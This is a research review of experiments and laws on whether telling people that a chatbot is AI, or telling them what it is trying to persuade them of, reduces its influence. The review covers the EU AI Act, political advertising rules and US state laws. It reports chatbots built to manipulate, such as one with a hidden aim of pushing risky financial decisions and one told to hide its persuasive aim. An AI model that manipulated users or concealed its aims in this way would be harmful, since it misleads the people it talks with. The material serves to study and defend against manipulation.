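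The evidence is mixed on whether disclosure matters less as people get used to chatbots. Growing familiarity could explain why disclosure mattered in 2019 but not in 2024, and the weaker effect on sales customers with AI experience supports this. But Ballot and colleagues ran their experiment later than Boissin and colleagues and found a larger penalty, the opposite of what growing familiarity should produce. Attitudes could keep moving in either direction, so legislators shouldn't assume the null results from 2024 will last.

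The evidence suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI does more to put them off dealing with it than to weaken its arguments once they are listening to them. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied both the disclosure and people's freedom to leave. A good test would use the same chatbot and notice, pay some people to stay, and let the others leave whenever they liked.

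### Side effects of AI labels

An AI label can change how people judge information even when it doesn't change how much the information persuades them. In Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, 433 people in China rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, styled after the social media platform Weibo. Half the posts were accurate and half were misleading. The researchers randomly added a red notice reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI" to some of the posts.

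The notice made accurate posts seem less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and misleading posts seem more credible, so people became worse at telling true from false. Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice led people to see false claims as objective, because they associate machines with objectivity. For true claims, it may have drawn attention to the lack of a human expert who could explain them and take responsibility for them.

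That explanation is speculative, and the experiment used only four misleading posts. The researchers chose posts that people already found rather implausible, so the notice may affect more convincing falsehoods differently. They also think that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. Gallegos and colleagues found that their label had no significant effect on how accurate Americans thought a message was, but they used only messages that they had checked for errors. Still, Lin and Zhang's result is a good reason to test labels on true and false content separately, because an average over both could hide a harmful change in each.

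There is more evidence that AI labels make accurate information less credible. Lin and Zhang cite Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them, because readers assume that AI did all the work. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A "Generated by AI" badge made the posts seem less credible and the agency less trustworthy and less expert. People also learned less from the posts. Changing "generated" to "edited" made no difference, so a health agency that uses AI only to tidy up its writing could lose just as much credibility.

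Schilke and Reimann (2025) find that individuals who disclose that they used AI are also trusted less. Honest users may therefore lose trust that others keep by staying silent.

Not disclosing AI use is also risky, because people may find out. After one group had read the posts, Long and colleagues told them that the agency had been caught using AI without disclosing it. This hurt the posts' credibility more than an upfront badge did, and made the agency seem less transparent. The sales chatbot, by contrast, did better when it disclosed its identity late in the call, but it did so without having been caught.

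Companies may also respond to a disclosure rule by making their systems sound more human. When Xu and colleagues added filler words and interjections to the truck drivers' chatbot, drivers became more likely to respond, their conversations lasted about 25% longer, and the probability that they intended to accept an order rose by about 10%. These features still helped when the chatbot had disclosed that it was an AI. A company could therefore obey an identity rule and still regain much of the influence it had lost through disclosure.

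## Does telling people what the AI is trying to do protect them?

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them reduces its influence more reliably than telling them that it is a chatbot. In political experiments from 2026, notices of persuasive intent roughly halved the chatbot's influence, while a similar notice in a shopping chat had a smaller effect. But making people harder to persuade protects them only if the persuasion would have left them worse off, and most of these experiments can't show whether it would have.

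### A campaign chatbot's instructions on display

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their campaign experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's identity rule took effect. Each of the 1,500 participants discussed one of 60 British policy proposals with the chatbot. Support for the proposal rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who were told only that they were talking to an AI. Among those who also read what the chatbot was trying to do and how, support rose by 6.3 points, which is 6.8 points less than with the identity notice alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

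The equivalence test showed that the identity disclosure made no meaningful difference to attitudes. Similar tests showed the same for how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it. Few people needed the disclosure to know they were talking with an AI. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no notice even remembered seeing an AI label.

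The intent disclosure made people more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale). They also found it more manipulative (by 0.62 points) and argued back more in their heads (by 0.49). In their typed messages, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in the other groups.

Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale, and people still moved towards the chatbot's position on average. Because there was little anger and no boomerang effect, persuasion knowledge explains the result better than reactance does. This isn't proof, because the researchers asked about arguing back only after people had given their final opinions. People who had decided not to change their minds might have remembered arguing more than they actually had.

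People who saw the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and agreed more with statements such as that organisations using this approach should be "publicly held accountable". The identity disclosure had no such effect. Part of the difference may come from one line on the intent disclosure card, which revealed that the chatbot had orders not to admit its aim. Disclosing intent might therefore do less harm to the reputation of a campaign that gave no such order.

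Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so a campaign should expect an effect smaller than 12.6 points on a typical issue. But this choice doesn't seem to explain the benefit of disclosure, because disclosing the AI's intent reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the half of the policies where people were harder to persuade and by 7.6 points on the other half.

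### A general warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a notice that any website could display without knowing what its chatbot would argue. The notice explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced and may present information selectively, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". The two studies had 3,208 American participants in total.

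In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of four opinion questions and a decision about which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the chatbot's side by 1.8 points out of 100 (95% interval 0.7 to 2.9).

In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, a difference just short of statistical significance. A third group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, and its shift was 3.5 points smaller than that of people who saw no warning.

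When Orchinik and Rand combined the studies, they found that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Measured in points, the combined reduction was 2.06. These figures seem to conflict, because 2.06 is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who saw no warning moved on average.

The conflict can arise from averaging alone. Suppose a chatbot moves people 4 points on housing and 12 points on the minimum wage, and a warning halves both shifts, reducing them by 2 and 6 points. If the housing study is far larger, an average that gives more weight to precise results will put the reduction at little more than 2 points. If the average shift without a warning counts both topics equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2 by 8 gives 25%, although the warning removed 50% of the persuasion on each topic.

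Something like this probably happened here. The housing study had about 500 people for each combination of warning and argument style, while the other study had only about 27 for each combination of warning and topic.

With so few people per topic, chance can make the shift in the unwarned group look too large, which makes the warning look more effective than it was. The calculation also tends to give more weight to topics where this happens, so the pooled percentage could be too high.

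Another problem may make the percentage understate the share of persuasion that the warning removed. The chatbots almost always argued against people's starting views, and people who give extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when asked again. This drift makes the measured shift larger than the real persuasion. "Roughly half" is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for a reduction of 2 to 3 points.

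The warning seems to have made people more guarded in this conversation, but it did not noticeably reduce their trust in generative AI in general. That trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 2.4.

### Which part of an intent disclosure does the work?

Naming the chatbot's side added only 0.27 points to the effect of the general warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the reported test implies an interval of roughly 3 points in either direction, so naming the side could have doubled the warning's effect or cancelled most of it.

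Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment can't isolate the effect of disclosing the chatbot's aim either, because their card also disclosed its side, its method and the fact that it had been told to hide the aim. Any of these four disclosures could have caused most of the effect.

Older research suggests that it matters little exactly what people are told. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 experiments in which some people were warned that they would hear an argument against their views. On average, they were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who heard the same argument without a warning, compared with a reduction of 0.25 in the British experiment. The effect was 0.45 when the warning mentioned only the intent to persuade, 0.42 when it gave only the topic and the position, and 0.39 when it gave all three. Each of these three figures comes from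 seven experiments or fewer, so they could have missed small differences, but any clear warning of an opposing argument seems to make people harder to persuade.

None of the 2026 experiments tested the kind of notice a law might require, which could be only a plain statement such as "this chatbot works for a campaign that supports a flat tax". That statement contains neither an accusation nor a secret. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also cast doubt on whether AI systems are accurate and balanced, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card exposed a secret. A plain notice might work almost as well, as Wood and Quinn's results suggest, or people might not care about it.

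Wood and Quinn also report that, in six experiments comparing topics of high and low personal importance, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on the important topics and by 0.01 on the others. When people did an unrelated task between the warning and the argument, the warning had no detectable effect. Warnings therefore seem to work by giving people a reason to prepare objections, which they do only if they care about the topic and have time to think.

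People also want to think well of themselves. In 20 experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before the argument, people had already moved towards the position they were about to hear, especially when they expected an expert to argue it. Wood and Quinn think they shifted early so that they wouldn't feel gullible later. This early agreement didn't last once the argument arrived, but the same motive could affect the 2026 results, because someone who has just read that a machine will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. Both research teams measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they can't show whether the difference lasted.

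### Marking tactics during the conversation

Users have to remember a warning shown before the chat, while the chatbot can adapt to each of their replies. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that marks manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, a compulsory notice warns that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply shows whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can click to see the suspect phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve. A summary of the whole conversation appears in the corner.

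The researchers tested the marked window on 488 Americans who wanted advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people towards risky financial decisions. People with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with the marked window moved 3.3. After accounting for differences between topics, the marked window reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

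People with the marked window also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Their plans to act on its advice fell too, but less than their opinion of its ethics.

This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the tags may not have caused it. Everyone with the marked window also saw the compulsory notice, which alone might have accounted for most of the reduction. Many people made little use of the help. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues warn that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people enough to keep them talking to a system they should leave.

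A bigger problem is that a browser tool for the public would have to detect tactics from the text alone. In the study, the researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the window displayed that choice as a tag. They also tried detecting tactics from the text, but gave up. Two human readers agreed only moderately about which tactics 100 replies contained, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

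Tactic marking could therefore work today only if the operator cooperated, and an operator with a harmful hidden aim has no reason to. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much false alarms would undermine good advice.

### Why did the shopping label do less?

| Experiment | What the notice told people | Reduction in influence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot's aim, side, method and secrecy | 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.3) |
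| Orchinik and Rand, housing | AI can be prompted to persuade | 1.8 points (0.7 to 2.9) |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 topics | AI can be prompted to persuade | 3.2 points (−0.04 to 6.5) |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 topics | The same, plus this chatbot's side | 3.5 points (0.1 to 6.9) |
| Smith and colleagues | This chatbot could be manipulative, with tactics and motives marked | 12.1 points (7.9 to 16.3) |
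| Salvi and colleagues | This chatbot promotes some products, with a label on each | 5.7 percentage points (−1.1 to 12.6) |

The last row measures the percentage of people who chose a sponsored book, while the others measure points on an opinion scale, so it is fairer to compare the share of the influence that each notice removed. Persuasion had added 34.4 percentage points to the choice of sponsored books, so a notice that halved this effect would have removed about 17 points. Even the wider interval, which is corrected for multiple comparisons, only reaches 15.2 points. The shopping notice therefore probably removed a smaller share of the influence than the campaign chatbot's disclosure did, although the shoppers who saw the notice and those who didn't took part in different months.

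One reason may be that the notice told shoppers which books the chatbot was promoting but not how it would promote them. Much of the steering seems to have come from the flat descriptions and caveats the chatbot gave the other books, which had no label. It also used nearly the same tactics with the label as without it. A notice that the chatbot would undersell the other books might have helped more, but nobody has tested one.

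The stakes were also low, and Wood and Quinn's results suggest that warnings do little when people don't care much about the outcome. In addition, shoppers who distrusted a recommendation still had to choose one of the books, whereas people who distrust a political argument can keep the opinion they already had.

Research on sponsored content, such as paid posts and product placement, is similarly mixed. *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that disclosure made people's attitudes towards the brand less favourable. *Informing Consumers about “Hidden” Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016), an earlier review of 21 studies, found no consistent effect on brand attitudes or intentions to buy. Few people noticed the disclosures, but those who did became more aware that someone was trying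 to persuade them.

In *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020), a sponsorship label provoked more distrust when people had also read a message about how advertising tries to influence them. That might explain why a label is weak on its own. It doesn't fully explain the book experiment, where shoppers saw both a label and a warning, though the warning was a brief notice about promotion and didn't explain how persuasion works.

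### Would these notices work outside an experiment?

#### Forced reading

Although participants in the campaign experiment had to sit through the disclosure card, only 79.1% of those shown the intent disclosure remembered it afterwards, compared with 97.8% for the shorter identity disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it. If only a fifth of users at home read and remembered it, the average reduction might be about 1.7 points (0.2 × 8.6). This assumes that people who read it voluntarily would react like the paid participants, and that the notice has no effect on everyone else.

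Better design can make disclosures more effective. Boerman and van Reijmersdal recommend showing a disclosure for at least three seconds and explaining any logo in words. Timing probably matters too. If a few minutes of distraction can wipe out a warning's effect, a line in the terms of service will do little against an argument made weeks later. A short notice at the start of each persuasive conversation is more likely to work.

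Notices might also make people leave, but the campaign experiment could hardly detect this because people who quit gave up a payment. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit before the chat began.

#### Habituation

None of these experiments tested what happens when people see the same notice every day for a month. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their notice may weaken as people get used to it. People who tried an early version of the DISARM window worried that repeated warnings would become a burden, and they largely ignored a side panel that listed every tactic. A law that put the same warning on every chatbot, including those with nothing to sell, would make people get used to it faster and make it less informative. This is a serious weakness of the general warning, because its main advantage is that it can be used on any chatbot.

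Training people to resist AI persuasion might make constant notices unnecessary. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and AI systems then persuaded them less. People also thought they understood AI better after the exercise, but neither this nor any change in trust explained the reduction. The effects of training may last longer than those of a notice, but few people will take a course before asking a chatbot about a mortgage.

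#### False and vague statements

The researchers wrote honest disclosures and could check them against the chatbot's instructions. But a company would write its own disclosure and could describe a sales agent as a "personal guide to better choices", which is vague enough to be hard to disprove and might make people trust the agent more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

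An operator could also comply fully with a disclosure rule and then adapt the chatbot to counter the notice's effect. The campaign chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it couldn't respond to their suspicion. A chatbot in a real campaign could begin by admitting its aim, praise the user for being sceptical and offer to answer the toughest objection. Some of the shopping chatbots already did something similar when they presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The experiments may therefore overstate how well disclosure would work once companies optimised their chatbots against it.

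### Do warnings also weaken accurate arguments?

Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, even though its claims were mostly accurate. The researchers had an AI system check 12,681 factual claims from the chatbot against web sources, and it rated 95.7% of them as accurate. About half of the rest scored exactly on the borderline. However, the chatbot presented only the facts that favored one side.

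It isn't obvious whether this protects people. A voter who hears seven accurate points in favour of a policy and none against it may end up too favourable, and a reminder to look for flaws corrects for that. If the policy is a good one that the voter had misunderstood, the same reminder slows down learning. The experiment didn't measure which opinion was better informed, and people would disagree about the answer on most of the 60 policies. After the estimate for each policy was adjusted using data from the others, all 60 showed a reduction.

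The effect of disclosure is easier to judge when the chatbot is clearly right or clearly harmful. Smith and colleagues' chatbot pushed people towards bad decisions, so resisting it protected them. The warnings about political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested had the opposite effect, because they made people keep economic beliefs that most experts reject.

Regulators would want warnings to produce discernment, meaning that they reduce the influence of misleading arguments more than that of sound ones. A test would give the same warning to people who talk with an accurate, balanced chatbot and to people who talk with a deceptive one, then compare how much it reduced each chatbot's influence. None of these experiments did this. Orchinik and Rand list it as future work, and so does *Train Yourself as an LLM*.

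A notice alone might not protect people. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were very bad at telling which persuaders had made things up, so those who argue back probably rely on what they already believe, which helps them if those beliefs are right but hurts them otherwise.

The case that disclosing intent informs people is much stronger. Nearly four in five people remembered the disclosure, and they were more aware that the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

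## What do current laws and proposals require AI systems to disclose?

Most laws on chatbots require them to reveal that they are AI, and a few require them to reveal who is paying. None of the laws below requires a chatbot to tell people what its operator instructed it to argue, although this kind of disclosure halved a campaign chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The EU's law on political advertising comes closest, but it probably covers few chatbots.

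### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that it informs those people they are interacting with an AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A campaign that builds its own chatbot therefore has to comply. If it instead uses another company's finished chatbot under that company's name, that company has to comply. Providers outside the EU also have to comply if people in the EU use the system's output. These details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can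 settle what the law means.

The duty to disclose applies only when the AI itself communicates with people. Someone who uses AI to draft messages, then reviews and sends them personally, doesn't have to disclose it. The rule therefore wouldn't cover most of the scam work that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. But the European Commission warns companies that they can't avoid disclosure just by having a human available to step in. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need a disclosure unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them.

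#### What counts as telling people?

Providers can choose how to inform people, as long as the notice is clear, stands out from its surroundings and appears no later than the first interaction. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice, such as a banner or an opening message, will usually be enough. It rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", and purely technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs". It also advises providers not to show so many notices that people stop reading them, a problem known as "banner blindness".

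In riskier settings, such as financial or health advice and AI companions, the Commission expects chatbots to remind users during the conversation that they are talking to an AI. Chatbots must also disclose this whenever someone asks. The chatbots that Gressel and colleagues tested never disclosed that they were AI. A company that offered a chatbot like that in the EU would be breaking the law as the Commission interprets it.

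#### The exception for obvious cases

Providers don't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI if this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exemption could easily have covered most chatbots. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 98% to 99% of the people who used a campaign chatbot knew it was an AI, whether or not they were shown a notice.

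The European Commission interprets the exception much more narrowly and would apply it only when there is "almost no doubt" that the person is dealing with an AI. Providers also can't rely on it if the public can use the system and some of those users, such as children or elderly people, might be less likely to recognize it as an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, but a helpdesk chatbot on a website doesn't.

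Many people will therefore already know what the notice tells them, so it is unlikely to change their opinions. But if a chatbot has a million users and 1% to 2% of them would otherwise be mistaken, the notice could inform 10,000 to 20,000 people. The real share may be higher, because participants in online experiments are probably more used to chatbots than the general public. The notice could therefore be useful to some people even if its average effect is close to zero.

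#### Does Article 50 require more than identity disclosure?

The text of the chatbot rule requires only identity disclosure, but the European Commission adds in its guidelines that AI agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This would be a form of sponsor disclosure.

It is unclear how far the extra duty to disclose whom an agent represents would hold up. Article 50 doesn't mention it, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has added a requirement legislators never passed. It is also unclear which persuasive systems count as agents. The Commission's examples are systems that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts and buy things, whereas a campaign chatbot might only make arguments. A shopping assistant might comply by naming the shop that runs it, though customers would learn more from the names of the publishers that paid for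 promotion.

EU consumer law may close part of this gap. It bans misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service, even when a chatbot complies with Article 50. The AI Act also separately bans some manipulative techniques, and adding a notice doesn't make them legal.

Article 50 also covers systems that recognise emotions, which could help a chatbot choose its arguments. Whoever uses such a system must tell people that it is operating, but they don't have to explain its purpose, according to the European Commission's FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

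#### Marks and labels on content

Article 50 also requires providers to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can detect that the content is AI-generated. People don't normally see these marks. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, must put a visible AI label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest.

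A chatbot's argument in a private conversation doesn't need this visible label. The European Commission counts text as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and its example of unpublished text is a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. Ordinary advertising copy is exempt too, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety.

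A campaign that posted an AI-written policy argument online would normally have to label it, but not if a person with relevant knowledge had reviewed it, including its facts, and someone took editorial responsibility for it. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their AI-written messages, so a campaign that did the same could probably publish them without a label. This exemption gives campaigns a reason to check their facts, which may help readers more than a label that had no clear effect on their opinions.

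#### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the content rules. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, so chatbot providers have to work out from the law and the guidelines how to comply.

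Companies that break any of the Article 50 rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain to them. The European Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company provides both the chatbot and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

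The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, changed little in Article 50. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. Generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their content, a deadline that has now passed. The amendments also changed how the Commission approves codes of practice. The identity rule for chatbots started on schedule.

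#### What is the rule supposed to achieve?

The European Commission says the rules in Article 50 should help people make informed decisions and decide how much to trust an AI, and should reduce deception and "manipulation at scale". Experiments support the aim of informed decisions better than the aim of reducing manipulation. A notice can tell people what they are talking to, but in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment it didn't make the chatbot meaningfully less persuasive.

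Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the size of the effect may differ in EU countries because they tested British adults. They also note that their result doesn't show whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post.

### Political advertising in the EU

The EU requires much more disclosure from political advertisers than from chatbot providers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement needs a label identifying it as political and a notice that is easy to find. According to the news site EUbusiness, the label and notice must name the sponsor and the election or referendum concerned, and state how much the sponsor paid and whether it used targeting. An advertiser that uses personal data to target people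 must also explain the main criteria and logic it used to select them.

This is sponsor disclosure, and partly intent disclosure. Someone who sees, before an election, that a political party paid for an advertisement can infer that the party wants their vote. But the notice doesn't reveal how the advertisement tries to persuade them, or what the advertisement leaves out.

#### The consent rule

Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if they collected it from those people and got their explicit, separate consent to use it for political advertising. ACT (2024), a trade association of European commercial broadcasters, adds in its guide to the law that people must be able to withdraw their consent through the notice. People who refuse must also have an alternative that doesn't involve processing their data. Advertisers shouldn't ask again if someone has already expressed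 a choice automatically, such as through a browser setting. Targeting people using sensitive data, such as their ethnic origin or political opinions, is banned altogether.

This rule covers consent to the use of data, not consent to persuasion. A party can still show everyone the same advertisement without asking permission.

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the law took full effect, and blamed its requirements. Voters therefore lost some openly labelled advertisements along with the targeted ones that worried legislators.

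#### Does it apply to chatbots?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation "does not govern AI chatbots". This is true of chatbots in general, because the rules apply only to political advertising, and answering a question about taxes isn't advertising. The law also excludes editorial content and personal opinions.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a party's own chatbot. Osborne Clarke (2025), a law firm, describes the definition of political advertising as broad and says the rules apply regardless of medium. Messages that a party pays a chatbot company to send to voters might therefore count as advertisements, and would then need a label and a notice naming the party.

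Even then, the consent rule might not cover much of what the chatbot does, because the rule is mainly about using data to choose who receives an advertisement. A campaign could send everyone the same opening message and then let the chatbot adapt its arguments to each person's replies, and it is unclear whether that would count as targeting. The gap may not matter much, though, since tailoring made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

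### US state laws

In the United States, most disclosure rules for chatbots come from the states, and they differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose.

| Law and year it took effect | When it applies | What people must be told | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001), 2019 | Someone uses a bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | It is a bot | Identity |
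| Utah's AI disclosure law, 2024, amended 2025 | A consumer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI for high-risk services | It is an AI | Identity |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law (HB 452), 2025 | Someone uses a mental health chatbot, or it advertises a product to them | It is an AI; which messages are advertisements; any sponsorship or business tie | Identity and sponsor |
| Maine's chatbot law (LD 1727), 2025 | A business's chatbot could make a reasonable consumer think it is human | It is not human | Identity |
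| New York's AI companion law, 2025 | Someone talks to an AI companion | It is not human, with a reminder every three hours | Identity |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243), 2026 | A reasonable person could think a companion chatbot is human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | It is an AI; minors also get a reminder every three hours | Identity |
| New York's synthetic performer law, 2026 | An advertisement contains an AI-generated performer | The performer is synthetic | AI label |

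California's bot law deals most directly with persuasion, but it applies in few cases. It covers only operators who intend to mislead people about a bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages, and who do so to sell goods or services or to influence a vote in an election. The law probably wouldn't cover "Jessie", the charity chatbot with a human name, because it asked for donations and sold nothing. It also wouldn't cover a chatbot promoting a policy if there was no vote to influence. The law might not apply to an operator who disguised a bot to win votes if everything the bot said was true.

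Maine's law doesn't require intent to deceive, which makes it easier to apply to businesses. But it covers only trade and commerce, so political campaigns don't have to follow it.

Utah's general law mostly leaves it to consumers to ask whether they are dealing with an AI. This makes it weak against a well-disguised AI, because people who suspect nothing are unlikely to ask. But the law protects companies from penalties if their AI discloses what it is at the start and throughout the conversation, which gives them a reason to disclose this without being asked.

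New York and California passed their companion laws more out of concern about emotional dependence and suicide than about persuasion. Both laws exempt ordinary customer service chatbots. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Utah's mental health law is the only one in the table that requires sponsor disclosure in a conversation. If a chatbot recommends a product to someone seeking help, it must identify the recommendation as an advertisement and disclose any deal behind it. The law also bans companies from using what people type to target these advertisements. The ban may matter more than the disclosure, since a "Sponsored" label had at most a modest effect in the book experiment. But people may react more strongly to sponsorship when seeking help with their mental health than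 when choosing a book.

A shopping assistant with secret sponsors could satisfy all the identity rules in the table by saying it is an AI. General advertising law would have to address the sponsorship. Many states also require labels on AI-generated images, audio or video in election advertising, but these laws mostly don't cover chatbots that argue by text.

### Bills in the US Congress

Federal proposals have also focused on AI labels and identity disclosure. The AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, both from 2023, would have required labels on AI-generated content, but neither passed.

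In October 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which is mainly about protecting children from AI companions. As introduced, it would make every chatbot tell all users, adults as well as children, that it is an AI at the start of each conversation and again every 30 minutes. The state companion laws require reminders much less often. People who use chatbots for hours at work would see the notice many times a day and would probably soon stop reading it.

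### China and South Korea

China has some of the broadest labelling rules. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. A chatbot can meet the visible-label requirement with a prominent notice in its chat window, which can also tell users that they are talking to an AI. Social media platforms must also check for hidden labels and mark posts that appear to be AI-generated.

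Lin and Zhang found that such a notice made people worse at telling accurate posts from misleading ones, which raises doubts about this approach. Their experiment was small, but the Chinese rules apply to a huge number of posts, so even a slight effect could matter.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. These services would have to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

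South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product or service uses generative AI, label what it generates, and clearly disclose deepfakes. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's €15 million. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. As in China, companies don't have to disclose what their chatbots are trying to persuade people to do.

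### Do the proposals follow from the experiments?

Some researchers have used their own persuasion experiments to argue for different rules. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is based on Gallegos and colleagues' study of AI-written policy messages. It recommends that policymakers combine labels with other safeguards, such as media literacy education and showing AI-generated content to fewer people.

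The study supports the warning about labels, but the brief overstates the findings in places. It refers to labels' "inability to affect persuasiveness", but the data are consistent with a modest reduction. It also says the result held regardless of demographics, although older participants responded more weakly. The study can't show how labels would work on a sales chatbot, because all the messages were written arguments on topics where few people have strong views.

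The study tested only labels, so it provides no evidence that the suggested alternatives work. Orchinik and Rand's general warning has since provided some support for media literacy, but reading a notice just before a conversation is very different from taking a course at school. These experiments did not test whether showing people less AI-generated content would help.

Stanford HAI also published a brief in August 2026, *Designing Loyalty*, that calls for companies that develop or deploy AI agents to have a duty of loyalty. The duty is meant to address conflicts of interest, such as when a shopping assistant is supposed to help the customer but earns money from sponsors. It would limit what the agent could do for its sponsors and set what it had to disclose.

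#### Binding disclosure of purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose going further than most current laws by requiring disclosure of a chatbot's intent and instructions, in addition to the identity disclosure that Article 50 already requires. These disclosures would be binding on the operator and open to audit. They suggest that the reasoning behind the EU's political advertising law would be a better model than rules about whether content is authentic.

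Their experiment supports the main proposal well, but it gives less support to the political advertising law as a model. The researchers told everyone, including people who saw no notice, that the chatbot was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". This is roughly what that law would disclose about who sent the message and what they wanted, and the chatbot was still very persuasive.

The details about the chatbot's method, or about its orders to hide its goal, may therefore have caused much of the reduction. People may also have paid little attention to the campaign's aim until they saw it on a card they had to keep open. Naming a real sponsor that people distrust might have a larger effect than mentioning an unnamed campaign. An experiment could test this by comparing the full intent disclosure with a notice giving only the sponsor's name and the policy.

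The audit requirement is easier to justify, because companies would write their own disclosures and users can't see the instructions. An auditor would have to compare the instructions with the public statement and with samples of real conversations. The company wouldn't need to publish its full instructions, but it would need to keep a record of them, because otherwise it could change them for an election or a sale and change them back before the audit.

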